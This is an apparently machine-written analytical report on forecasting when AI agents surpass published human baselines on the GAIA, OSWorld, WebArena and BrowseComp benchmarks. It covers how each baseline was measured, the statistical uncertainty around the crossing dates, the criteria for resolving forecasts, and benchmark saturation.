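# Forecasting when AI agents reach human-level scores on tool-use and web-browsing benchmarks

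## The benchmarks and what counts as human-level on them

An AI agent is a language model that chooses an action, such as a web search, a mouse click or a few lines of code, sees the result, and chooses again until it stops. Researchers compare agents by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. Several of the teams behind agent benchmarks have also published the score that a group of people got on the same tasks. People have tried to predict the month in which an agent would first beat that score by fitting curves to past scores, extrapolating the length of task that agents can finish, and asking forecasters for their judgment.

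Agents passed the published human scores on two of these benchmarks, GAIA and OSWorld, between late 2025 and mid-2026, so many of the forecasts can now be compared with outcomes. How informative a correct or incorrect forecast is depends on how reliable the agent and human scores are. The human score usually came from a small group of people who tried each task once or twice.

### One question, worked through

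*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) includes a sample question with a photograph of the label on a pint of ice cream. The task is to work out how far the butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, as reported by Wikipedia in 2020. The answer must be a signed number with one decimal place, and the correct answer is +4.6.

The agent receives the question, the photograph and a note on the answer format. It could read the fat and weight per serving off the label, then search for Wikipedia's article on ice cream. Because the question specifies 2020, it would open a version from that year in the article's history and find the federal minimum for fat. It would then divide fat by weight, subtract the minimum, round the result and submit it. A marking program compares the submission with the answer on file.

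Mialon and colleagues chose such questions because people find them tedious rather than difficult. They are hard for an agent because they take many steps, and one mistake, such as misreading a label or using a page from the wrong year, makes the answer wrong. If an agent got each step right 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get through a ten-step question without a mistake only 60% of the time.

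The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it tools, memory, prompts and rules for retrying. Sometimes the choice of scaffold hardly matters. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 49.7% on GAIA's public questions in one scaffold and 50.3% in another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2% and 37.0% in the same two scaffolds, but the higher score also came with a high reasoning setting, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the scaffold. Elicitation means working on scaffolds and prompts, and using computing power, to get the best score out of a given model.

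An agent's success rate is the share of a benchmark's tasks it completes correctly. The frontier score is the highest success rate reported for any system up to a given date. The human baseline is the success rate of a particular group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. A crossing is the first date on which a reported agent score exceeds that baseline.

### GAIA

GAIA, by Mialon and colleagues at Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT, has 466 questions in three levels. Level 1 (146 questions) generally needs at most one tool and five steps. Level 2 (245) needs several tools and roughly five to ten steps, and Level 3 (75) can need any number of tools and steps. The researchers applied these limits loosely. The annotator who wrote one Level 1 question, about the enrolment figure of a clinical trial on acne, recorded taking eight steps and eight minutes to answer it.

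The questions call for web browsing, some code, and the reading of images, spreadsheets, PDFs, audio and video. An agent may use whatever tools it has. It never has to do more on a website than click, so there is no posting, uploading or booking. Every answer is a number, a few words or a short list, which a program marks by near-exact match, and nobody grades the route. The team released the answers to 166 questions and withheld the other 300 for a public leaderboard. (Later users count 165 public questions, which would leave 301.)

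GPT-4 with plugins, the best system of the time, scored 15% overall, with 30.3% on Level 1, 9.7% on Level 2 and 0% on Level 3. These scores overstate what it could do on its own, because a person picked the plugins for each question. AutoGPT, an early scaffold that let GPT-4 choose its own tools, scored 14.4% on Level 1 and 0.4% on Level 2.

The human score of 92% is the share of checkers' attempts at valid questions that were correct. To check each question, two people who had not seen it answered it independently. The question counted as valid if both agreed with its author, or if one agreed and the other had made a mistake. Of 623 new questions, 68% passed, and the team repaired or dropped the rest.

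Under that rule, the human score could not have been below 50%, because every valid question has at least one right answer out of two, and questions that both checkers got wrong were left out of the calculation. A score of 92% means that one of the two checkers made a mistake on about one valid question in six. It is a fair measure of how often careful people make mistakes on questions that other people can answer, but a poor guide to how an ordinary person would do on all 623 questions.

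The annotators worked for pay through the data company Surge AI. All lived in the United States, and most had at least a bachelor's degree. Mialon and colleagues give percentages for age and sex that are consistent with as few as 23 annotators. The checkers averaged 6.8 minutes on a Level 1 question and 17.7 minutes on a Level 3 question, where their score fell to 87%.

### OSWorld

In *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the agent has to leave a computer in the right state instead of giving an answer. The benchmark's 369 tasks run on a virtual machine with Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and ordinary programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice suite, the Thunderbird mail program and the GIMP image editor. Of these, 268 tasks involve one program and 101 involve several. The agent sees a screenshot, a text listing of what is on the screen, or both, and replies with mouse and keyboard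 commands. In the original tests it had to finish within 15 steps.

Each task has its own scoring script, which fetches the relevant file or setting from the machine and inspects it. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies from the browser, the script checks the cookie data for any from Amazon. The benchmark uses 134 different checking functions, and some tasks allow partial credit.

Thirty of the tasks are impossible because they involve features that a program has dropped or never had, and the correct response to these is to declare failure. An agent that declared failure on every task would therefore score 8.1%. In the original tests, the best agent, GPT-4 working from the text listing, scored 12.24%, and the best result from screenshots alone was 5.80%.

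For the human baseline, Xie and colleagues had computer science students attempt every task. The students had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or the software before. They succeeded on 72.36% of tasks (267 of 369), which is consistent with a single attempt per task. Their median time was 112 seconds, though many tasks took 900 seconds or more. Success rates varied little between types of software, from 70.5% to 75%.

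"Human-level" on OSWorld means the level of capable novices. Someone who edits pictures in GIMP every week would presumably do better than a student opening it for the first time, and an agent that scores 73% may still be well short of that regular user.

### WebArena

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working copies of four kinds of website: an online shop, a forum modelled on Reddit, a code-sharing site running GitLab, and an administration site for an online store. It also includes a map, a calculator, a scratchpad and an offline Wikipedia. Since everything runs on the tester's own machines, the pages stay the same from one test to the next, unlike those used for GAIA.

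The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, with about three variants each. Some ask for information, such as when the user last bought shampoo. The marking program checks these answers for an exact match or for certain required words, or has GPT-4 judge whether they mean the same as the reference answer. Other tasks require changing something on a site, such as posting a question about whether one needs a car in New York. For that task, a program finds the newest post and checks its forum and wording. As in OSWorld, some tasks are impossible, and the right answer to those is "N/A".

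The best GPT-4 agent scored 14.41%. Adding one sentence to its prompt that told it to stop if a task looked impossible lowered its score to 11.70%, because it then gave up on more than half of the possible tasks.

WebArena's human baseline comes from five graduate students in computer science. They attempted 170 tasks, each from a different template, and completed 78.24% of them, taking 110 seconds per task on average. In half of their failures, they misread the request (giving a distance instead of a travel time, for example), left out part of an answer, or filled in a form only partly. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that other people might score differently, and note that an average user may not know what a merge request is.

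While testing their own benchmark, Xie and colleagues also had testers attempt 100 WebArena tasks under the same procedure. The testers scored 88%, ten points above the published baseline. The five graduate students behind that baseline would have scored about 89% if they had avoided slips and failed only where they were badly off target, so the two groups may have differed more in care than in ability. A forecaster who used 88% as the bar would have had to predict that agents would reach human level later, by five months if the top agent score rose two points a month.

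### BrowseComp

BrowseComp, which Jason Wei and colleagues published in 2025, contains 1,266 questions whose answers are short facts, hard to find and easy to check. *LakeQA* (2026) describes how the writers created each question. They started from a fact and added conditions until no other answer fitted. They then had to confirm that up to five simple searches did not turn up the answer, and that strong models of the day, including GPT-4 and OpenAI's deep research agent, failed to answer the question. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer added more conditions.

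People score high on GAIA and low on BrowseComp partly because of how the questions were screened. GAIA kept questions on which people agreed, whereas BrowseComp reworked questions that people solved quickly. BrowseComp's screening also affects machine scores.

Humans score low on BrowseComp. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark of the same type, recruited annotators to try questions from both benchmarks using only web search. They had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones.

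An agent can therefore reach human level on BrowseComp while failing more than two-thirds of the questions. In the same study, eleven models run in a common scaffold scored between 51% and 77%. One open-weight model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries without any tools. The comparison favors the model, since people had only one try, but a model without search can still outscore people who have it on a test meant to measure searching.

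### What the human figures measure

The four human baselines come from different groups of people. GAIA's comes from paid annotators working on questions that had already passed a check, OSWorld's from students new to the software, WebArena's from graduate students in a technical field, and BrowseComp's from persistent searchers attempting questions that had been made harder for people like them. "Human-level" therefore has no single meaning across these benchmarks, and reaching it on one is weak evidence of how close agents are to reaching it on another.

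Time limits alone can greatly change what counts as human-level. *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of long web searches, put human performance close to 100% because human annotators had produced all the reference answers, in sessions of one to two hours. When people were then given 12 minutes per task, about as long as the agents took, their scores dropped substantially. The same agent score could therefore be above the 12-minute human level and below the near-100% one.

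*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean relative of BrowseComp, shows how a short time limit can lower human scores on hard questions. Four native speakers shared 60 questions, with one attempt and 30 minutes for each. They ran out of time without an answer on 44, so they can't have got more than 16 right. *K-BrowseComp* states that its human figures do not cover people with unlimited time or people working together. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) used six evaluators with a master's or doctoral degree and a background in language technology, and let them work for two hours. A chart could label both results "human" despite these different conditions.

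Psychologists and engineers have criticized such baselines for some time. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) examines claims that machines had beaten people at language and image tasks. Some of the studies behind these claims didn't report how many people were tested, and others didn't report how participants were recruited or how much they differed from one another. One claim about image classification relied on a single annotator. The paper recommends designing tests around the known differences between people and programs, and giving both the same items. It also recommends following standard practice in experimental psychology by piloting the task, choosing a suitable group of participants that excludes the research team, and reporting the spread of results.

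The agent benchmarks only partly meet the rule that people and agents should be compared on equal items. In WebArena, the students did 170 tasks and the agents did 812. In OSWorld, the agents had to stop after 15 steps, while some of the students worked for 15 minutes. GAIA's checkers scored 92% on the questions that passed validation as first written (about 424, based on the 68% pass rate). The released set has 466 questions, presumably because it includes repaired ones.

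Another complaint is that a benchmark's answer key may not match what people think. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that 117 people given items from nine benchmarks agreed with the official label only 69.7% of the time on average. On one task, judging whether a remark was supportive, agreement was 45%, below chance. The items were mostly matters of opinion, such as humour and morals, so the finding applies only weakly to GAIA, which asks factual questions, such as one about the butterfat content of a pint of ice cream. The paper also distinguishes "human-level", which means matching people's accuracy, from "human-like", which means making similar errors and being unsure in similar places. Forecasts about GAIA or OSWorld concern only human-level performance.

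The human scores also reflect less effort than the agent scores. A tester typically gets one try, no practice and little reason to check the answer. An agent's developers may spend months on the scaffold and can spend as much as they like on each question. One run of Claude Opus 4 in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost $666 for 165 questions, or about $4 each. The testers' careless mistakes in WebArena suggest that a bonus for accuracy might have raised the human score by several points.

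Published standards for human baselines differ in strictness. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives full marks for the human baseline to any benchmark that states a human score and explains how its makers obtained it, so WebArena's baseline of five students would qualify. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a stricter reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, the time allowed, and any important differences from the AI test.

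*Mind2Web 2* (2025) probably has the most careful human baseline for web tasks. It assigned each of 30 tasks to three people who had neither written nor reviewed that task, drawn from a group of seven who had first done well on two trial tasks. They could give up after 30 minutes if they saw no way to solve the task, or after an hour if they saw a way but it was too tedious to finish.

Measuring a human score near 75% to within two percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,800 independent attempts. On a benchmark of OSWorld's size, that means five people per task, which is practical when the median task takes two minutes. On BrowseComp, where people may search for two hours before giving up, the same number of attempts could take more than 3,000 hours.

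### How sure is a crossing?

If the questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions its designers might have written, an agent's success rate is an estimate of the score it would get on an endless supply of similar questions. For a score of *p* on *n* questions, the typical distance between the two scores, called the standard error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95% of the time, the two scores are within two standard errors of each other.

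The first GAIA score above the human score of 92% was 93.36%, or 281 of 301 questions correct. The lead is about 1.4 points, roughly equal to the standard error of √(0.9336 × 0.0664 / 301). On OSWorld, the first score above the human score of 72.36% was 72.6%, on 361 tasks, eight fewer than in the original set. The standard error is about 2.3 points, while the lead is 0.24 points, less than the 0.28 points that one task is worth.

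The human scores have errors of their own, which the same formula gives if one treats every attempt as independent.

| Score | Attempts | Success rate | Standard error (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, human checkers | about 847 | 92% | 0.9 | 90.2–93.8% |
| GAIA, first agent above them | 301 | 93.36% | 1.4 | 90.5–96.2% |
| OSWorld, students | 369 | 72.36% | 2.3 | 67.8–76.9% |
| OSWorld, first agent above them | 361 | 72.6% | 2.3 | 68.0–77.2% |
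| WebArena, graduate students | 170 | 78.24% | 3.2 | 72.0–84.4% |
| WebArena, Xie and colleagues' testers | 100 | 88% | 3.2 | 81.6–94.4% |

The first agents to score above humans on GAIA and OSWorld did not lead by a statistically significant margin. For a significant lead on GAIA, an agent would need to answer 285 of the 301 questions correctly, or 94.7%, if the human score of 92% is treated as exact. On OSWorld, it would need about 76.8% on the same assumption, or closer to 79% allowing for error in the students' score.

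Someone who cares only about these 301 questions, for example to settle a bet about a leaderboard, can reasonably leave the luck of which questions the designers wrote out of this arithmetic. But the score still depends partly on luck. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) points out that GAIA agents use live web results and chain many steps together, so the same agent can get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next.

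Crossings also favour lucky runs, because a crossing is the first score above the human baseline. If ten teams had agents that would each solve 92% of GAIA-like questions in the long run, and their errors were unrelated, the best of the ten would score about 94.4% on average. The effect is smaller in practice because real entries face the same questions and often use the same underlying models, but it still makes the first crossing happen before agents are actually as good as the baseline.

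Errors of this size matter most near the top of the scale. Once the best systems all score close to a benchmark's ceiling, the gaps between their scores are smaller than the noise, so the benchmark can no longer be used to rank them. Researchers call this saturation.

### What a forecasting question must fix

A forecasting question needs a resolution, meaning a ruling on what the answer turned out to be. These benchmarks are defined so loosely that two honest judges can rule differently unless the question specifies four things in advance.

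A score's meaning depends partly on the version of the benchmark. GAIA has a public set with known answers and a hidden test set, and scores on the public set are easier to inflate. WebArena now has an audited release, WebArena-Verified, with corrected tasks and reference answers. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses it in place of the original. OSWorld has also been revised and has a successor.

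A forecasting question needs a numerical threshold, because "human-level" on WebArena could mean 78.24% or 88%. It also needs a rule for whether any lead over that threshold counts, even one smaller than a single task, or whether the agent must exceed it by a stated margin.

A forecasting question should also specify which systems are permitted, how many attempts count, and the limits on steps and spending. GAIA's first AI score relied on a person choosing plugins, which a question about agents should probably rule out. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a report on one GAIA agent, distinguishes Pass@1, the chance of a right answer in a single run, from Pass@N, the chance of at least one right answer in N runs. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time would have a Pass@3 of 97% if its runs were independent.

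Finally, the forecasting question has to specify which source verifies the score, and whether the relevant date is when the agent was run or when the result was published. The score may come from the developer's announcement, a leaderboard that marks submitted answers, or an outside group that reruns the agent, and these can be months apart.

A question about GAIA that covered all this might read, "By 31 December 2025, will the public leaderboard show a score above 92.0% on the hidden test set for a fully automatic system that submits one answer per question, without choosing among repeated runs?" Without the word "hidden", a score on the 165 questions whose answers anyone can download could also count.

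## When agents passed the human scores

Agents had passed GAIA's human score of 92% by April 2026. They passed OSWorld's human score of 72.36% sometime between October 2025 and April 2026, depending on which results one accepts. On BrowseComp, people solve about 30% of the questions, and an agent scored well above that on the day the benchmark came out. On WebArena, the best agent was still about four points below the human score in early 2026.

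| Benchmark (human score) | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (92%) | November 2023 | GPT-4 with plugins | 15% |
| | End of 2024 | Top leaderboard entry | 65.12% |
| | February 2025 | Deep Research | 67.36% |
| | By 16 April 2026 | Two entries, tied | 92.36% |
| | 3 June 2026 | CustomGPT.ai Research Lab v22 | 93.36% |
| OSWorld (72.36%) | April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.24% |
| | End of 2024 | Best agent | 24.5% |
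| | September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% |
| | October 2025 | OSAgent | 76.26% |
| | December 2025 | Agent S3, best of ten runs | 72.6% |
| | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% |
| | July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% |
| | August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |
| WebArena (78.24%) | July 2023 | GPT-4 | 14.41% |
| | Early 2026 | Top leaderboard entry | 74.3% |
| BrowseComp (about 30%) | April 2025 | Deep Research | 51.5% |
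| | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9% |
| | By 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 90.1% |
| | June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, several agents | 93.3% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |

### GAIA's last twenty points

GAIA scores rose by 50 points in the benchmark's first 13 months. The figure of 65.12% for the end of 2024 comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, which used it to settle a question that its user romeodean (2024) had posed, *What will be the best score on the GAIA benchmark before 2025?*

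OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web at length and writes up what it finds, followed in February 2025. It runs on o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. Steel.dev, which tracks agent benchmark scores, lists it at 67.36% with one run per question. When OpenAI ran it 64 times on each question and scored the answer that the runs agreed on, it reached 72.57%, about five points higher.

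The entries that later came close to the human score mostly combined models from several companies. By 16 April 2026, two of them were tied at 92.36% (278 of 301 questions). Alibaba Cloud's OPS-Agentic-Search combined three American models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.6) with three Chinese ones (Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek 3.2 and Alibaba's own Qwen). openJiuwen-deepagent ran on GPT-5, used hints from o3, and delegated some tool use to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude.

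Steel.dev's list has no submission dates, so it's hard to say exactly when the first of these appeared. Alibaba's entry uses a Claude 4.6 model, so it can't be older than February 2026, when Anthropic released the first of those models. The newest model the list names for openJiuwen-deepagent is GPT-5, from August 2025, so agents may have passed the human score some months before April.

Mialon and colleagues published the human score as a whole number, so the exact figure could be anywhere from 91.5% to 92.5%, and 92.36% may not be higher. The first score above that whole range is the 93.36% that appeared on GAIA's official leaderboard on 3 June 2026. That entry scored 97.85% on Level 1, 91.82% on Level 2 and 87.76% on Level 3, the last barely above the human score of 87%.

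New models contributed little to the June entry. It combines GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both ten months old by then, with a mathematics model and Nemotron-ToolOrchestrator-8B, a small NVIDIA model that decides which tool or larger model should handle each part of a question. NVIDIA's own entry with this orchestrator had scored 90.37%. The label "v22" suggests that the team had made many versions. If it submitted several of them, each score would have helped it choose the next change, even though the answers stayed hidden.

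No single model on Steel.dev's list passes 92%. The best score there that clearly belongs to one model is Deep Research's. This may be because few developers submit a model on its own, and newer models might do far better than Deep Research.

GAIA scores rose much later on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the source for Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), than on the official leaderboard. Princeton's best score went from about 20% in January 2025 to 74.5% that September, but the best official score had passed 65% before Princeton's series began. The Princeton team runs models in its own scaffolds on GAIA's public questions, while entrants to the official leaderboard can use any system. Based on Princeton's scores, Stanford HAI put agents 17.5 points below people in the same year that the official leaderboard showed agents ahead.

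### OSWorld's several crossing dates

AGI, Inc., a start-up that builds computer-use agents, was the first to report a score above the students' 72.36%. *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (2025) gives a score of 76.26% for the company's OSAgent as of 23 October 2025, based on 274.52 points, including partial credit, on 360 tasks. If OSAgent had failed the other nine tasks in the full set of 369, it would still have scored 74.4%.

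The company credits reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. It also trained OSAgent to check the result of each action and correct itself on the next turn. But the training material included OSWorld tasks, which the company ran in large numbers on OSWorld's virtual machines. If these were the test tasks or similar ones, 76.26% overstates how well OSAgent would do on tasks it had never seen, which is how the students were tested.

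OSWorld's own team has checked results for OSWorld-Verified, a rebuilt version from July 2025 that, according to gentic.news' *GPT-5.5*, fixed more than 300 bugs in the tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the checked results up to 7 August 2026, and OSAgent is not among them.

Agent S3 has the first verified score above 72.36%, with 72.6% dated 11 December 2025. Its maker, Simular (2025), announced the result five days later and credited a method called Behavior Best-of-N, in which several agents attempt the same task separately and the system picks the attempt that looks best. This result used ten attempts per task, with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

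In Yutori's table, Agent S3 with Opus 4.5 and a single attempt averaged 66.0% over five runs, so choosing among ten attempts (and adding GPT-5) raised the score by 6.6 points. An earlier version that used only GPT-5 gained 7.3 points in the same way, from 62.6% to 69.9%. The Agent S3 scaffold seems to have added nothing else, since Stanford HAI lists Opus 4.5 at 66.3% without it.

People can reasonably disagree about whether to compare an agent's best-of-ten score with the score of people who had one try. Best-of-ten also requires ten copies of the machine, which are easy to make on a benchmark, but an agent working on someone's actual computer can't send an email ten times and keep the best one.

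Lenovo's HIPPO Agent, which also uses Opus 4.5, was the first verified system to outscore the students in a single attempt, with 74.5% on 25 February 2026. On 8 March, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within a quarter of a point of the students' score on its own, without an agent framework. OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4 that month, but the verified results do not include it. The first models to outscore the students on their own in the verified results were Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, at 73.1%, and H Company's Holo3, a model specialized for computer use, at 80.4%, both dated 20 April 2026.

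| Rule for which scores count | First above 72.36% | Date | Months after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any developer's own claim | OSAgent, 76.26% | 23 October 2025 | 18 |
| Verified, picking among attempts allowed | Agent S3, 72.6% | 11 December 2025 | 20 |
| Verified, one attempt per task | HIPPO Agent, 74.5% | 25 February 2026 | 22 |
| Verified, one attempt, a model without a framework | Holo3, 80.4%; Kimi K2.6, 73.1% | 20 April 2026 | 24 |
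| Verified, at most 15 steps | None (best 64.2%) | – | – |

The last row matters because the original tests limited agents to 15 steps. Nearly all the high scores come from agents allowed 100 steps, and the extra steps make a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The best verified result at 15 steps is GBOX Agent's 64.2%, from November 2025. The newest models may be able to pass the human score in 15 steps, but their developers seem to have stopped testing them that way. The students weren't limited to 15 steps, so 100 steps is arguably the fairer comparison.

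A stricter rule would require a statistically significant lead, which takes a score above 76.8%, or above about 79% after allowing for error in the students' score. Laiye's OpenAPA with Gemini 3.1 Pro had the first verified score above the lower threshold, 78.3% on 17 April 2026. Holo3 passed the higher one three days later. OSAgent's 76.26% falls just short of both. I would prefer one of the April dates if it weren't for the human score.

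The students' score was measured before the repairs. If broken tasks caused some of their failures in 2024, the students would score higher on OSWorld-Verified, and the date when agents passed them would be later.

The verified results also show that the gains came first from scaffolds and later mostly from the models themselves. In July 2025, o3 alone scored 23.0% with 100 steps, while Simular's Agent S2.5, a scaffold built around the same model, more than doubled that to 56.0%. Models then improved at using a computer unaided. Anthropic's went from 35.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 43.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 62.9% for Sonnet 4.5 and 72.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Scaffolds still help some models. Pointer's agent scored 81.5% with Sonnet 4.6 in May 2026, nine points more than the model alone.

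By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% without a framework, close to the 85.0% that Anthropic had claimed for it in June, according to R&D World (2026). The highest verified score was 90.2%, achieved with a framework from the company Intelligence Indeed that can also write code instead of clicking. Most of these results come from a single run. Holo3's two runs had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so a gap of a point or two between systems is weak evidence of which is better.

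### BrowseComp, passed at release

OpenAI published BrowseComp in April 2025 with a score of 51.5% for Deep Research, about 20 points above the human score, so forecasters never had a chance to predict the crossing. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* (2026) lists much lower scores for other models of the time: 0.6% for GPT-4o, 1.9% for GPT-4o with browsing, and 9.9% for the reasoning model o1 without browsing. Neither browsing nor reasoning alone was enough to reach the human score, and OpenAI notes that it had trained Deep Research for tasks of this kind.

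OpenAI's later models scored 54.9% (GPT-5, August 2025), 77.9% (GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025) and 89.3% (GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026). GPT-5.5 Pro had passed 90% by the end of May. A good part of the rise comes from the extra computing that "Pro" versions use on each question. The standard version of GPT-5.2 scored 65.8%, 12 points below Pro. For GPT-5.5 the difference was under six points.

Context management also raises scores. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long search fills that space with old pages. Software can delete or condense this history so that the search can continue. Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7 scored 52.0% without context management and 67.5% with it. The choice of method also affects the score. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 69.0% when the software condensed the history and 78.6% when it deleted the history.

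Developers have also split the search among several agents. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% with several, the highest score in R&D World's June 2026 table. According to Agentpedia, a site that summarized Anthropic's report on the model, the best arrangement used subagents, which work on parts of a question at the same time. They saved the most time on questions that were hard for earlier Claude models.

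At least some of the progress, though, comes from the models themselves rather than from more computing. Claude Mythos Preview scored 86.9% to Claude Opus 4.6's 83.7% while using 4.9 times fewer tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

A weak setup can hide most of this progress. Parallel, a company that sells web search to developers, tested GPT-5.4 with at most 25 searches and page visits per question. The model scored 53.0% with Parallel's best-scoring search service and 40.0% with search from Exa, a competitor. OpenAI had reported 82.7% for the same model. Parallel has a commercial interest in the comparison between search services, but even its best result is about 30 points below OpenAI's.

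Scores have moved little since the spring of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released that September, lists scores of 91.5% for the new model, 90.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 90.8% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI credits the model's overall abilities to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not say which of these helped with browsing.

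### WebArena

WebArena is the oldest of the four benchmarks, and its human score went unbeaten the longest. Stanford HAI reports that agents' best success rate rose from about 15% in 2023 to 74.3% in early 2026, compared with 78.24% for the five graduate students. That was still almost 14 points below the 88% that Xie and colleagues' testers scored.

Stanford HAI nevertheless describes WebArena as the agent benchmark in its report with the smallest remaining gap to people. That is true only because of the data it chose for the other benchmarks. For OSWorld, it used Claude Opus 4.5's score of 66.3%. Anthropic released that model on 24 November 2025, according to its *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025). Agent S3, using the same model, passed the students a little over two weeks later. A reader of the AI Index would have concluded that people still led on GAIA, OSWorld and WebArena, when a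 higher agent score had already been reported on two of the three or was about to be.

### The models of autumn 2026

By then, developers had begun to report computer use on harder tests. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a successor to OSWorld. This score can't be compared with Agent S3's 72.6% from December 2025 or the students' 72.36%, because the tasks are different and it includes credit for partly finished ones. For Mind2Web, a set of tasks on real websites, OpenAI reports speed. GPT-6 Astra and an update to the software around it finished tasks 1.9 times as fast as the existing setup with GPT-5.6 Sol.

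The two main releases of November 2026 continued this shift. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* highlights Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6 Astra had scored 59.3%, so the new score is about 64.5%. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. On the same test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%.

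### Months from release to crossing

Agents passed GAIA's human score within 29 months of the benchmark's publication, or within 31 months if we count only a lead too large to come from rounding. They passed OSWorld's after 18 to 24 months and BrowseComp's on the day it was published. They had still not passed WebArena's after about two and a half years, when Stanford HAI took its figures.

These numbers depend on how high each benchmark's human score was, as well as on how fast agents improved. Agents began at between 12% and 15% on GAIA, OSWorld and WebArena, but GAIA's human score is 20 points higher than OSWorld's. Deep Research reached 72.57% on GAIA, using 64 runs per question, 15 months after the benchmark's release. If GAIA's human score had been as low as OSWorld's, agents would have passed it sooner than they passed OSWorld's. Agents took 27 months to reach 90.2% on OSWorld, about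 as long as they took to reach 92.36% on GAIA.

Progress on WebArena looks slower than on OSWorld. Agents took about 30 months to reach 74.3% on WebArena, but they reached that level on OSWorld in 18 months by AGI, Inc.'s account and in 22 by the verified results. Part of the reason may be that WebArena came out nine months before OSWorld, so it had been out longer when reasoning models and training on computer use arrived. Scores on BrowseComp, the newest of the four benchmarks, rose from 51.5% to 90.1% in about 13 months, all after reasoning models had arrived.

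## How fast benchmarks saturate, and how capability jumps change the pace

BrowseComp scores passed 90% in less than half the time that OSWorld scores took. Benchmarks may now saturate sooner, or BrowseComp may just have come out when agents could already answer half of its questions. Four benchmarks are too few to tell. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 benchmarks and recorded 14 properties of each, including its age, its size and whether its answers are public.

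The team began with 61 reports that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. It kept benchmarks that appeared in at least five of these reports and had clear scoring rules and a current leaderboard, then added others to cover neglected types. All 60 benchmarks are text-only. The set includes a few agent benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, in which agents fix bugs in real software, but not GAIA, OSWorld, WebArena or BrowseComp.

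### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues measure how saturated a benchmark is using the gap between its best and fifth-best scores. They divide this gap by its standard error to get R, and define the saturation index as exp(−R²). The index is 1 if the top five scores are equal, 0.37 if the gap equals its standard error, and 0.02 if the gap is twice its standard error. They count 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

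On Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems, OpenAI's o3 came first with 99.2% and Claude Opus 4 came fifth with 98.2%. The index uses the usual formula for the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), but replaces the number of questions with its square root, so 500 questions count as about 22. This gives standard errors of 1.9 points for o3, 2.8 points for Claude Opus 4, and 3.4 points for the gap between them (the square root of the sum of the two squares). R, the gap divided by its standard error, is 1.0/3.4, or 0.30, and the index is 0.92.

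With all 500 questions in the formula, the standard error of the gap is only 0.7 points, and the index drops to 0.14, which counts as low. Most other benchmarks are at least as sensitive to this choice.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index using √*n* | Index using *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | Mixed tasks, regularly updated | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
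| Math-500 | Competition mathematics | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| BrowseComp | Web search | 1,266 | 3.2 | 0.79 | under 0.001 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

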